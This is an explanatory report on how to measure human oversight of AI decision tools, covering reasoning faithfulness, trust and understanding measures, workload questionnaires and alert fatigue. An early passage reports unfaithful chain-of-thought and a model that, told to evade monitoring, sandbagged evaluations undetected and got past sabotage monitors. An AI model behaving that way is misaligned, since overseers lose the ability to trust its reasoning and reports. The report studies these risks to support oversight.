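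| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Cues or hints acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Cues in exam questions | 59% |
| Several types of hint, averaged | 39% |
| Harmful hints in logic puzzles | 94.6% |
| Helpful hints in logic puzzles | Under 2% |

These results vary too widely for a single percentage to describe how faithful a model is. The rate depends on the kind of hint, the task and what the researchers count as disclosing the hint. An office that wants to know whether its model would disclose following a team leader's opinion has to test that hint on the kind of case the office handles.

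Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nothing has been planted in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether a claimant earned more in March than in April, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments is producing the yes. Reasoning models were generally more faithful on these tests too, but not completely faithful.

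The improvement may not continue. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the drop in monitorability as a "substantial decrease".

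Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. *Lie to Me* distinguishes it from faithfulness, because reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide things, so they don't show how often Astra would misstate its reasons for flagging a benefits claim. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Still, the findings show that results for a 2025 model may not hold for its successors.

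OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides encoded reasoning in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This makes sense, since a model that needs many written steps to reach an answer can't easily leave them all out. It is less reassuring for routine office work, where a model may be able to classify a simple claim without writing down any steps.

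### No record of the true reason

All these tests lack an independent record to check their results against, which accuracy measures often have. An office can sometimes find out whether a claim was fraudulent, but it has no such record of why a language model flagged it. The computation inside the model is hard to interpret directly, so researchers infer the reason from its behaviour. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that existing faithfulness tests can therefore be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, rather than how it works inside.

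The objection is weaker against the hint test, because the researcher supplies one of the causes. If the two files differ only in the team leader's note and the answer reliably changes, the researcher knows that the note made the difference and that the reasoning should mention it. But the test covers only the influences somebody thought to plant. A model's reasoning could mention the team leader's note every time it affected the answer and still leave out the effect of a foreign-sounding name.

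Researchers can test an explanation method by building a model whose rule they know, like the invented benefits tool, and checking whether the method recovers that rule. This can expose a bad method, but a method that works on a model with three weights may fail on one with billions.

Consistency is also worth measuring for its own sake. A caseworker may need to know only whether the recommendation would change if the late forms turned out to be a clerical error, not what happens inside the model. A removal test on that claim would show this without any written explanation. An office that can rerun its tool on edited files could offer caseworkers this check, provided the edited claim is still realistic.

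## What the decision-maker understands and trusts

A faithful explanation does not help a caseworker who misreads it or never opens it. Researchers therefore also ask people who receive explanations how well they understand the AI and how much they trust it. These questions are easy to ask, which is probably one reason they are so common. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings of this kind alongside counts of good and bad reliance.

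### Five measures of understanding

The table lists measures from the weakest evidence of understanding to the strongest, with a sample question for each about the invented benefits tool. The tool starts each claim at 20 points, adds 30 for late forms, 25 for a recent house move and 5 for part-time earnings, and flags a claim at 50.

| Measure | Sample question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "The explanation of this flag was detailed enough." | Agreement from 1 to 5 |
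| Self-rated understanding | "I understand how the tool made this recommendation." | Agreement from 1 to 5 |
| Knowledge of how the tool works | "Which adds more points, late forms or a house move?" | Share of answers that are right |
| Prediction of its output | "This claimant moved house in March and has part-time earnings, but returned every form on time. Will the tool flag the claim?" | Share of new claims predicted correctly |
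| Recognition of its errors | "The tool flagged this claim. Was it right to?" | Wrong flags rejected and right flags accepted |

Satisfaction and self-rated understanding are only opinions. A caseworker who wrongly believes that part-time earnings cause most of the flags may find the explanations clear and give both statements a 5. A factual question would expose the mistake, but only if the researcher thought to ask it. Some people can also recite the facts without being able to apply them to a particular claim.

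Asking people to predict the tool's output on new claims tests that. Researchers call this simulatability, because the person has to simulate the tool in their head. The claim in the table gets 50 points, so the correct prediction is that the tool flags it. Prediction scores need a baseline. If the tool flags 20 claims in 100, someone who always predicts "not flagged" gets 80 right, so a caseworker who gets 85 right has beaten that baseline by only five, out of a possible 20. A test with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged claims avoids this problem.

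Someone can predict a tool's output perfectly without knowing whether it is right. A caseworker who has memorised the points can predict every flag, including one on a claimant whose forms were late because she was in hospital. Oversight requires the caseworker to recognise that this flag is a mistake. Researchers can score that with planted errors and the sensitivity measure described earlier. But a caseworker who knows benefits law well might reject the flag without understanding anything about the tool, so a good score is evidence that the person catches errors but little evidence of how they do it.

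### Freezing the screen

Some people monitor a continuous stream of output instead of reviewing one file at a time. A nurse may watch a system that keeps updating its risk ratings for 12 patients, and needs to know at any moment what the ratings are and what they mean. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness. The best-known way to measure it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed for aircraft cockpits in the 1980s.

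The researcher stops a simulation at random moments, blanks the screens and asks questions at three levels. For the nurse, these might be "Which patients does the system rate as high-risk?", "Why did the rating for bed 7 go up?" and "Who will need a doctor within the hour?" The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record and calculates the percentage of correct answers at each level.

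The obvious problem is that the method interrupts work. Researchers can't blank the screens on a real ward, so they can use it only in simulations. After the first freeze, the nurse also knows what sort of question to expect and may start memorising ratings instead of watching patients. Blanking the screens also means the questions partly test her memory, although at work she could check the screens. Some researchers leave the screens on and time the answers instead, but the nurse then has to divide her attention between the questions and her work.

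### Preferring the less helpful explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether satisfied users make better decisions. If they did, offices could measure satisfaction instead of testing decisions. The study used photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. Its answers came with one of two kinds of explanation, either four plates it had classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

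In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, which is a test of simulatability. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the real task. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them had both recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
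| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the food** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar plates, but people who judged the food themselves trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Most people who judged the food also preferred the lists and called them more helpful, but they were considerably worse at noticing the AI's mistakes when they saw lists. A developer who chose between the two designs by asking users would have picked the one with which people missed more errors, and the prediction test would have shown no difference.

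The trust gaps are small, and with 12 questions per type of explanation, each person saw only about three AI errors with each type. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Explanations helped overall. People scored 46% without AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations, which is about what the AI scored alone.

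A third study asked 11 people to judge the food while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made participants study the explanations more closely than they otherwise would have. Asking reviewers to narrate their work to check their understanding may have the same effect.

Misleading explanations can also raise trust ratings. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations hid the bias as when they revealed it.

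### Clinicians with a biased AI

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, tested whether explanations protect professionals from a bad system. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without, and each worked through nine cases.

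Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline when they used a standard AI with explanations that highlighted parts of an image. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they used a deliberately biased AI, and explanations did not make up for the harm. Testing the explanations only with the standard AI would have made them look modestly successful.

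Some studies leave out cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explained advice, but the study used only cases in which the advice was correct. Anything that made people follow the advice more often would have improved accuracy in those cases.

A study's design can also make the benefit of a recommendation look like a benefit of its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan behind its prediction. The gain from highlighting could easily be due to chance. Without the prediction-only condition, the explanation could have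 seemed responsible for the full six-point gain, although most of it came from the prediction.

Researchers can test whether people read explanations by secretly giving them bad ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with an explanation that the researchers had scrambled by pairing facts about the patient with the wrong contributions to the dose. If scrambled explanations persuade clinicians as well as genuine ones, their content isn't what persuades them.

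### Telling people where the AI is weak

An AI system can also show people how likely it is to be right without giving reasons. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 American adults to judge from a table of facts whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Each person did ten practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

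| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups clearly outperformed people without AI. They also scored slightly above the AI's 80%, although Behzad and colleagues don't report a test of that difference. The feedback after each case may have helped by letting people learn how reliable the figures were.

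The researchers produced the accuracy figures in the last row by training a second model to find the kinds of people the AI made mistakes about. A caseworker might see, for example, that the AI is right 80% of the time overall but 60% of the time for people like the one being assessed. The second model was only 66% accurate at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones.

The researchers chose the cases so that the extra figure was a useful warning for half of the AI's errors, falling below 80%, and misleading for the other half. This shows how the information changed people's decisions. The table gives the odds of accepting the AI's prediction, relative to people who saw only the prediction:

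| Case | With the AI's confidence | With its accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| AI wrong, figure below 80% | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| AI wrong, figure above 80% | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

If people would otherwise accept 75% of the AI's predictions, multiplying the odds of acceptance by 0.6 would lower that to about 64%, and multiplying them by 2.8 would raise it to about 89%. People used the figures sensibly, but doing so left them worse off whenever the AI was confidently wrong. An office that wants to display the AI's confidence should first check in past cases whether recommendations marked "90%" were right about 90% of the time.

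Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing users the AI's accuracy on similar people helps them calibrate their trust slightly better than showing them its confidence. The evidence is weak, because the differences between the two groups when the AI was wrong could be due to chance.

Participants also rated statements such as "I am confident that I know how the AI makes its suggestions" from 0 to 100. These ratings did not differ clearly between groups, even though the extra information changed what people did. A developer who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the information made no difference.

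### What explanations cost sleep scorers

Experiments like these use people who are easy to recruit. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) cite reviews which found that only about 5% of evaluations of explainable AI test intended users on real tasks. Their own study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, did this with eight professional sleep scorers, who look through overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and movement for arousals, the brief disruptions that help doctors diagnose sleep disorders.

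Each scorer worked with the AI in four ways. The AI marked likely arousals either from the start or as a second check after the scorer had finished, with or without explanations. The explanations included the AI's confidence at each moment and the signals that had influenced it most. The researchers compared the results with the hospital's original scoring using the F1 score, which equals 1 when scorers miss no events and mark no false ones, and falls when they do either.

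| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **AI as a second check** | | |
| Median time | 38 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Scorers' F1 with AI | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| AI's own F1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| **AI from the start** | | |
| Median time | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Scorers' F1 with AI | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| AI's own F1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Kraft and colleagues measured performance by comparing the scorers' F1 with the AI's own on the same recording. They report that explanations improved performance on this measure by about 30% when the AI served as a second check (95% confidence interval 20% to 40%). When the AI helped from the start, the improvement was 8%, which could be due to chance. The scorers' F1 itself rose by only about 13% when the AI served as a second check, and it fell when the AI helped from the start.

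The adjustment accounts for each condition using a different patient's recording. It assumes that a recording that is hard for the AI is equally hard for people, which may not be true. With only one recording per condition, nobody can separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the patient, so the 30% is best treated as a promising result that needs repeating.

The extra time is easier to believe, since explanations take time to read and sessions took about twice as long with them in both set-ups. Part of the increase came from the study's rules, which required scorers to engage with the explanations, and Kraft and colleagues noticed that people sped up after the first few. At the study's median times, explanations would still add 72 minutes to the day of a scorer who handled four such recordings with the AI's help from the start.

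The AI's measured benefit also depended on which scoring was treated as correct. The scorers' F1 rose from 0.42 alone to 0.56 with the AI as a second check when they were compared with the hospital's scoring, which had also been used to train the AI. It stayed at 0.57 when they were compared with a consensus of the scorers themselves and the hospital. With the AI, they found 84% of the consensus events instead of 69%, but the share of their marks that matched the consensus fell from 51% to 44%. The AI seems to have brought them closer to one hospital's way of scoring without making them better at separating its good suggestions from its bad ones. The consensus is a shaky standard too, because the scorers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

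All eight scorers called the explanations completely understandable and said they helped in checking the AI's suggestions. Average trust was 7.3 out of 10 without explanations and 8.8 with them, slightly above the scorers' confidence in their own manual work (8.4). One scorer, who thought the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, accepted most of its suggestions. Only about a third of the AI's marks matched the consensus, and this scorer had the lowest F1 of the eight.

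Another scorer said the explained AI made the work much faster, but when using the AI as a second check, that person took about twice as long with explanations as without.

### Trust questionnaires

The sleep scorers rated their trust on a single scale. Many researchers use a 12-statement questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the person is wary of it. The other seven express trust or familiarity, for example that the system is dependable. To get a single score, researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12. Someone who gives every distrust statement a 2 and the other seven a 5 scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12, or about 5.4.

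Critics argue that the questionnaire tilts answers towards trust. In 2019 Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues pointed to the order of the statements, because all the distrust statements come first. Shuffling them is a simple precaution. Having more trust statements than distrust statements also has a small effect, since a careless person who answers 7 to everything scores 4.5, above the midpoint of 4. The wording may matter as well. A caseworker may deny that a points-based tool is deceptive because a list of points can't deceive anybody, and that answer counts as trust even if the caseworker thinks the tool is useless.

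Shorter forms are easier to repeat during a working day. In 2025 Melanie McGrath and colleagues published a three-item version covering confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. Buçinca and colleagues used one statement, "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food", after every four questions. A short form can track changes over time, but it gives less information about their causes. A caseworker might give a low rating because the tool makes mistakes or because management uses it to monitor staff.

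Raees and Papangelis distinguish perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show through their actions. The two can differ in either direction. Kraft and colleagues cite research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but still relied on it. A person may also use a system they distrust because their job requires it.

### When more trust does harm

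Suppose an office adds explanations to its tool, and average trust rises from 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale. Reviewers now side with the AI in 80% of their disagreements with it, up from half, but are no better at choosing when to do so. In the worked cases, the AI was right in 160 of the 220 disagreements. A weaker AI might be right in only 60.

| AI | Right decisions before | Right decisions after |
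|---|---|---|
| Right in 160 of 220 disagreements | 110 | 128 + 12 = 140 |
| Right in 60 of 220 disagreements | 110 | 48 + 32 = 80 |

The same increase in trust produces 30 more right decisions with one system and 30 fewer with the other. The office can't tell from the questionnaire which has happened, so it has to find out how often the AI is right when reviewers disagree with it.

One solution is to ask reviewers for an estimate that the office can check, such as "Of the next 100 flags, how many will be right?" If reviewers say 90 on average and an audit finds 70, they trust the tool too much. The office can also ask separately about different kinds of claim. Reviewers might expect 90 of every 100 flags to be right for both employed and self-employed claimants, when the true figures are 90 and 60. These reviewers don't know that the tool is less accurate for self-employed claimants, and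 raising or lowering their trust in all flags won't fix that.

### What trust scores can predict

Trust ratings are more useful for questions about adoption. People who distrust a tool may avoid it when they have the choice, and even an accurate tool does no good if people don't use it. Despite their findings, Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI. They recommend using such ratings alongside measures of performance.

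In the sleep study, high trust went with willingness to adopt the tool. Seven of the eight scorers said they would use the system as it was or with minor changes. They may not act on that intention, and they were probably more favourable than most. Kraft and colleagues report that many experts declined to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that the study would make their expertise public. A survey of volunteers tends to miss such people, but an employer introducing the tool would have to persuade them too.

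Behzad and colleagues came closer to a real choice by asking participants what share of their bonus they would give up to receive the AI's suggestions if they did the task again. An office could learn something similar without a questionnaire by making the recommendation optional for a few weeks and counting how often people open it.

When staff have little trust in a tool that audits show to be accurate, it is worth finding out why, because the reasons may be fixable. Staff may remember an early fault that the supplier has since corrected, or they may have noticed that the tool does badly on a group of claims, a problem the audit was too small to pick up.

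## Workload and strain during the decision

Staff may also avoid an accurate tool because checking its output is tiring. The sleep scorers took about twice as long when the AI explained its suggestions, but time alone doesn't show how hard people are working. A caseworker can spend a calm hour on one file or a frantic hour on 30. Workload is the mental demand a task places on someone while they do it, and researchers usually measure it by asking the person afterwards.

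### The NASA Task Load Index

The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of papers at CHI 2024, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

People rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance, each from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating means the person thinks they did badly. According to NASA's manual, this order has confused some people.

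The person then sees the scales two at a time, which makes 15 pairs, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5. Suppose a caseworker fills in the form after a morning of reviewing flagged claims:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
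| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Own performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **300** | **15** | **990** |

Weighted score = 990 / 15 = 66

Unweighted score = 300 / 6 = 50

The unweighted score is lower mainly because physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, counts for a sixth of it. Most researchers now use the unweighted version because the comparisons take time and, according to *Synthetic TLX*, have unclear benefit. *Weight watchers* points out that the comparisons also don't let people say that two scales matter equally. Anyone who answers consistently ends up with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so their top scale gets a third of the total weight and their bottom scale gets none, even if they thought the two were almost equally important.

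The 16-point gap matters when comparing studies. If one office reports a weighted score of 66 with AI and another reports an unweighted 50 without it, AI seems to have added a lot of work, though staff in both offices may have given identical ratings. *Assessment of Healthcare Provider Workload in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that the two versions correlate closely, but that doesn't make their scores comparable. They would correlate perfectly even if every weighted score were exactly 16 points higher. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) notes that the two averages can differ greatly in specific cases.

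Many medical studies also shorten the form. If it covered only mental demand, time pressure and effort, the caseworker would score 70. Comparisons are safest within one study that uses the same form throughout.

### Measuring without asking

Researchers can also estimate workload from performance on an extra task, or from the eyes and heart.

| Measure | What the researcher records | What else changes it | Cost in privacy at work |
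|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | Speed and misses on a simple extra job, such as pressing a key at each tone. Slower responses suggest less spare capacity | Practice, and which task the person puts first | Low, but the extra job distracts from real cases |
| Pupil size | Pupil diameter, which tends to grow with mental effort | Room light, screen brightness, emotion, age, some medicines | A camera pointed at the person's eyes all day |
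| Heart-rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to shrink under mental effort | Breathing, posture, movement, fitness, caffeine, illness | Health data, which may reveal a heart condition |
| Eye movements | Where the eyes rest, and for how long | Screen layout, experience, the contents of the case | A record of everything the person read or skipped |

Any of the influences in the third column can be mistaken for a change in workload, so it helps to vary the difficulty of the work deliberately. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) gave 24 novices six 16-minute air traffic scenarios that differed in traffic and complexity, and recorded their pupils, blinks and gaze with an eye tracker. Because the researchers set the difficulty, they could check whether the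 eye measurements changed with it. An office seldom knows in advance which files are hard, and its light changes through the day, so testing in a simulation would work better. Using volunteers and giving managers only group averages would also limit the intrusion.

Eye movements are better evidence of where people look than of how hard they work. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms, with and without AI, from 150 women. An eye tracker located the radiologists' gaze from reflections of infrared light (RSNA, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, 2025). With AI, they separated cancers from healthy cases better (0.97 against 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Their reading time hardly changed, but they looked directly at 9.5% of the breast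 instead of 11.1% and spent 5.4 seconds on the area of a lesion instead of 4.4.

Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and on these cases it was. But radiologists' eyes would move in much the same way if they had stopped searching wherever the AI marked nothing. Gommers told RSNA that low AI scores probably reassured the readers, which helps only when the low score is right. Testing readers on cancers that the AI missed would best show whether the narrower search is safe.

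### Workload with and without AI

The widest survey of the medical evidence comes from Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, who found 21 studies with 2,885 participants. Thirteen of them tested tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In the strongest, a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues with 238 physicians, both of the tools on trial reduced task load. In a smaller crossover trial by Hudson and colleagues, 40 clinicians' scores fell from 221 to 118, or by 47%. (Gong and colleagues also print 60.7% for this result, which doesn't match the scores.)

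Some of the most striking results are based on very little evidence. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that NASA-TLX workload scores in a network of emergency departments fell from 72.1 to 31.9 after such a tool was introduced. Only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the survey beforehand and 15 afterwards, and the two groups were mostly different people. All 15 were active users of the tool, so the second survey left out anyone who had tried it and given up.

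These tools also write notes rather than recommend decisions, so doctors still make the diagnosis without AI help. There is less evidence on tools that do recommend decisions, and the findings are more mixed. The first three rows below come from Gong and colleagues, and the last from *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*.

| Tool | Comparison | Workload without the tool | Workload with it |
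|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts in a children's emergency department (2025) | 40 doctors, nurses and other clinicians, before and after | 43 | 57 |
| AI that marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI (2024) | 91 cases, before and after | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software for massive blood transfusions (2023) | 44 clinicians in a simulation, against paper | 64.5 | 57.1 |
| AI reports for mental health assessments | Against ordinary referral information | 3.9 out of 6 | 3.5 out of 6 |

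One likely reason for the split is that the transfusion software replaced paper the staff already had to consult, while the sepsis alerts added something to respond to. This is only a guess, because Gong and colleagues rate the evidence on imaging AI and decision support as very low certainty. In the mental health study, clinicians reported less mental demand and hurry with AI, but no clear difference in how hard they had to work.

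Reading times are less favourable to imaging AI. In the prostate study, reading took 23.1 minutes with AI and 15.7 without. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a junior radiologist's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds per patient and a senior's from 89 to 103. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, two radiologists also took longer to read children's scans with AI. A radiologist may find a longer reading easier, so these results don't contradict the questionnaires.

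"Workload" can also mean the amount of work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculates the effect of AI replacing one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram in Norway. Radiologists' screen-reading would halve, but their overall workload would fall only slightly to moderately, because each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds and they have other duties. In *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, 17 of 34 respondents saw no change in workload from AI and 11 saw a reduction.

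Supervising AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, may be more demanding than checking one recommendation at a time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users must pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices, judging whether each step is safe and anticipating the consequences. The paper draws this argument from research on human attention and reports no workload scores of its own. Researchers could collect some by asking programmers to complete the NASA-TLX after sessions with and without permission prompts. However, few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, so low scores with the prompts would be hard to interpret, since they might mean that programmers weren't checking carefully.

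### When the work is too easy

People who watch for rare events miss more of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, reviewed 34 articles on the problem. Controllers disengage when they have too little to do and lose track of detail when they have too much. Aich and colleagues conclude that current monitoring systems can't reliably distinguish the two states, even though they need opposite remedies.

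A workload score can therefore fall because people have stopped checking the AI's work. Suppose the caseworker in the example stops opening files and accepts every flag. Their ratings might drop to 20 for frustration and 10 for everything else, which lowers the unweighted score from 50 to about 12. The performance rating improves because someone who never looks for errors has little reason to think they missed any. The tool would look very successful on the questionnaire, but an office that also plants errors would see the catch rate fall sharply.

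Short experiments can easily miss boredom. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes an air traffic simulation with eight minutes each of high automation, ordinary equipment and malfunctioning automation. Traffic stays heavy throughout, which suits a study of overload but gives participants no time to get bored. The phases come in a fixed order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the malfunctions from the effect of time at the screen.

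Handing the easy cases to AI avoids boredom but leaves people with cases that are harder on average. If a radiologist reads 90 normal scans with a workload of 20 each and 10 difficult ones with a workload of 70 each, the average workload per scan is 25. Once AI takes the normal scans, the radiologist reads far fewer, but the average rises to 70, with no easy scans in between. *Radiologist burnout* adds that normal scans help radiologists recalibrate and remember what healthy anatomy looks like.

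### Checks that people dislike

Designers can make people think before they accept a recommendation, for example by asking for their own answer first or delaying the AI's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such checks reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An office that chose the design with the lowest workload or the happiest users might well remove a check that reduces over-reliance.

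The extra effort is still a drawback. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, estimates that reading a scan first and reviewing the AI's marks afterwards adds 77.5 seconds per case, while seeing the marks from the start saves 11.4 seconds. Chance could explain either figure, but the first is useful for a rough calculation. At 77.5 seconds each, 1,000 cases would take an extra 21.5 hours. If the check prevented 20 errors, that would be about 65 minutes of work per error, which seems reasonable for preventing a missed cancer but excessive for preventing a misfiled form. An office could also reserve the check for the kinds of cases where past audits show that the AI is unreliable.

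### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts, including the useful ones, after they have seen too many. As with the drug warnings described earlier, a high override rate may reflect poor alerts rather than fatigue. PECARN, a research network for children's emergency care, describes a model for predicting sepsis that would find nine in ten cases but raise 59 alerts for every child who develops it. A nurse who examined each child and dismissed 58 of the 59 alerts could be right every time.

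Suppose two nurses each receive 590 such alerts, ten of them for children who go on to develop sepsis:

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on, child developed sepsis | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Acted on, child did not | 50 of 580 | 58 of 580 |
| Alerts dismissed | 531 of 590 (90%) | 531 of 590 (90%) |

Nurse A dismisses alerts sensibly. Nurse B acts on one alert in ten whether or not it is useful, so B's sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) is zero.

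That still doesn't prove that B is fatigued, because B may never have been able to tell the alerts apart. Fatigue implies a change, so the hospital would need to compare B's responses to similar alerts early and late in a shift, or after few alerts and after many. A falling catch rate isn't enough on its own either, because the prevalence effect could also cause it. If d′ falls as B sees more alerts, fatigue is a much better explanation.

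Published figures rarely show whether staff override alerts because they are tired or because the alerts are poor. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model in 2023. The article attributes this to fatigue and the burden on staff as much as to the model, but the model also missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms, so ignoring it may have been partly reasonable. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with the intention to override. The survey took place at a single point in time and didn't record whether nurses actually overrode alerts. Fatigue may make nurses want to override alerts, but nurses who find the alerts useless may also say they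 are tired of them.

Repeat alerts are a good place to start cutting alerts, because they often add no new information. In one children's intensive care unit, 486 of 895 sepsis alerts over three months were repeats, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. A hospital could suppress repeats on randomly chosen wards and test whether nurses there become better at recognising the useful alerts that remain.

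### Interpreting a workload score

People usually fill in the NASA-TLX after the task, so their answers depend on memory. NASA's manual cites two simulations, one of helicopter flight, in which ratings lost little information when people gave them later while watching a replay. A caseworker who rates a whole day at the end of it has no replay and may mostly remember the worst file. Collecting ratings right after a few randomly chosen cases would reduce the problem, but it would cause some interruptions.

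There is also no agreed score at which workload becomes too high. Researchers often compare their results with a meta-analysis by Grier and colleagues, in which the median score for medical tasks was 50.6 and the middle half of scores ran from 39 to 61. For example, *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* places an average of 66.7 during a disaster exercise in the "upper stress level". That average is above the meta-analysis's 75th percentile of 61, but a quarter of any set of scores lies above its 75th percentile, even if nobody was overloaded. The meta-analysis also mixes weighted and unweighted scores. Compared with those scores, the caseworker's workload in the example is unusually high if it is weighted but average if it is not.

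Self-reports can also disagree with physiological measures. A caseworker might rate their workload at 30 while their heartbeat suggests strain. They may have grown used to the pressure, or be reluctant to admit it to an employer who reads the forms. Their heartbeat may also reflect physical exertion, such as running up the stairs. Neither measure is the ground truth for the other, but repeating both on the same person under similar conditions would at least rule out recent exertion as the explanation.

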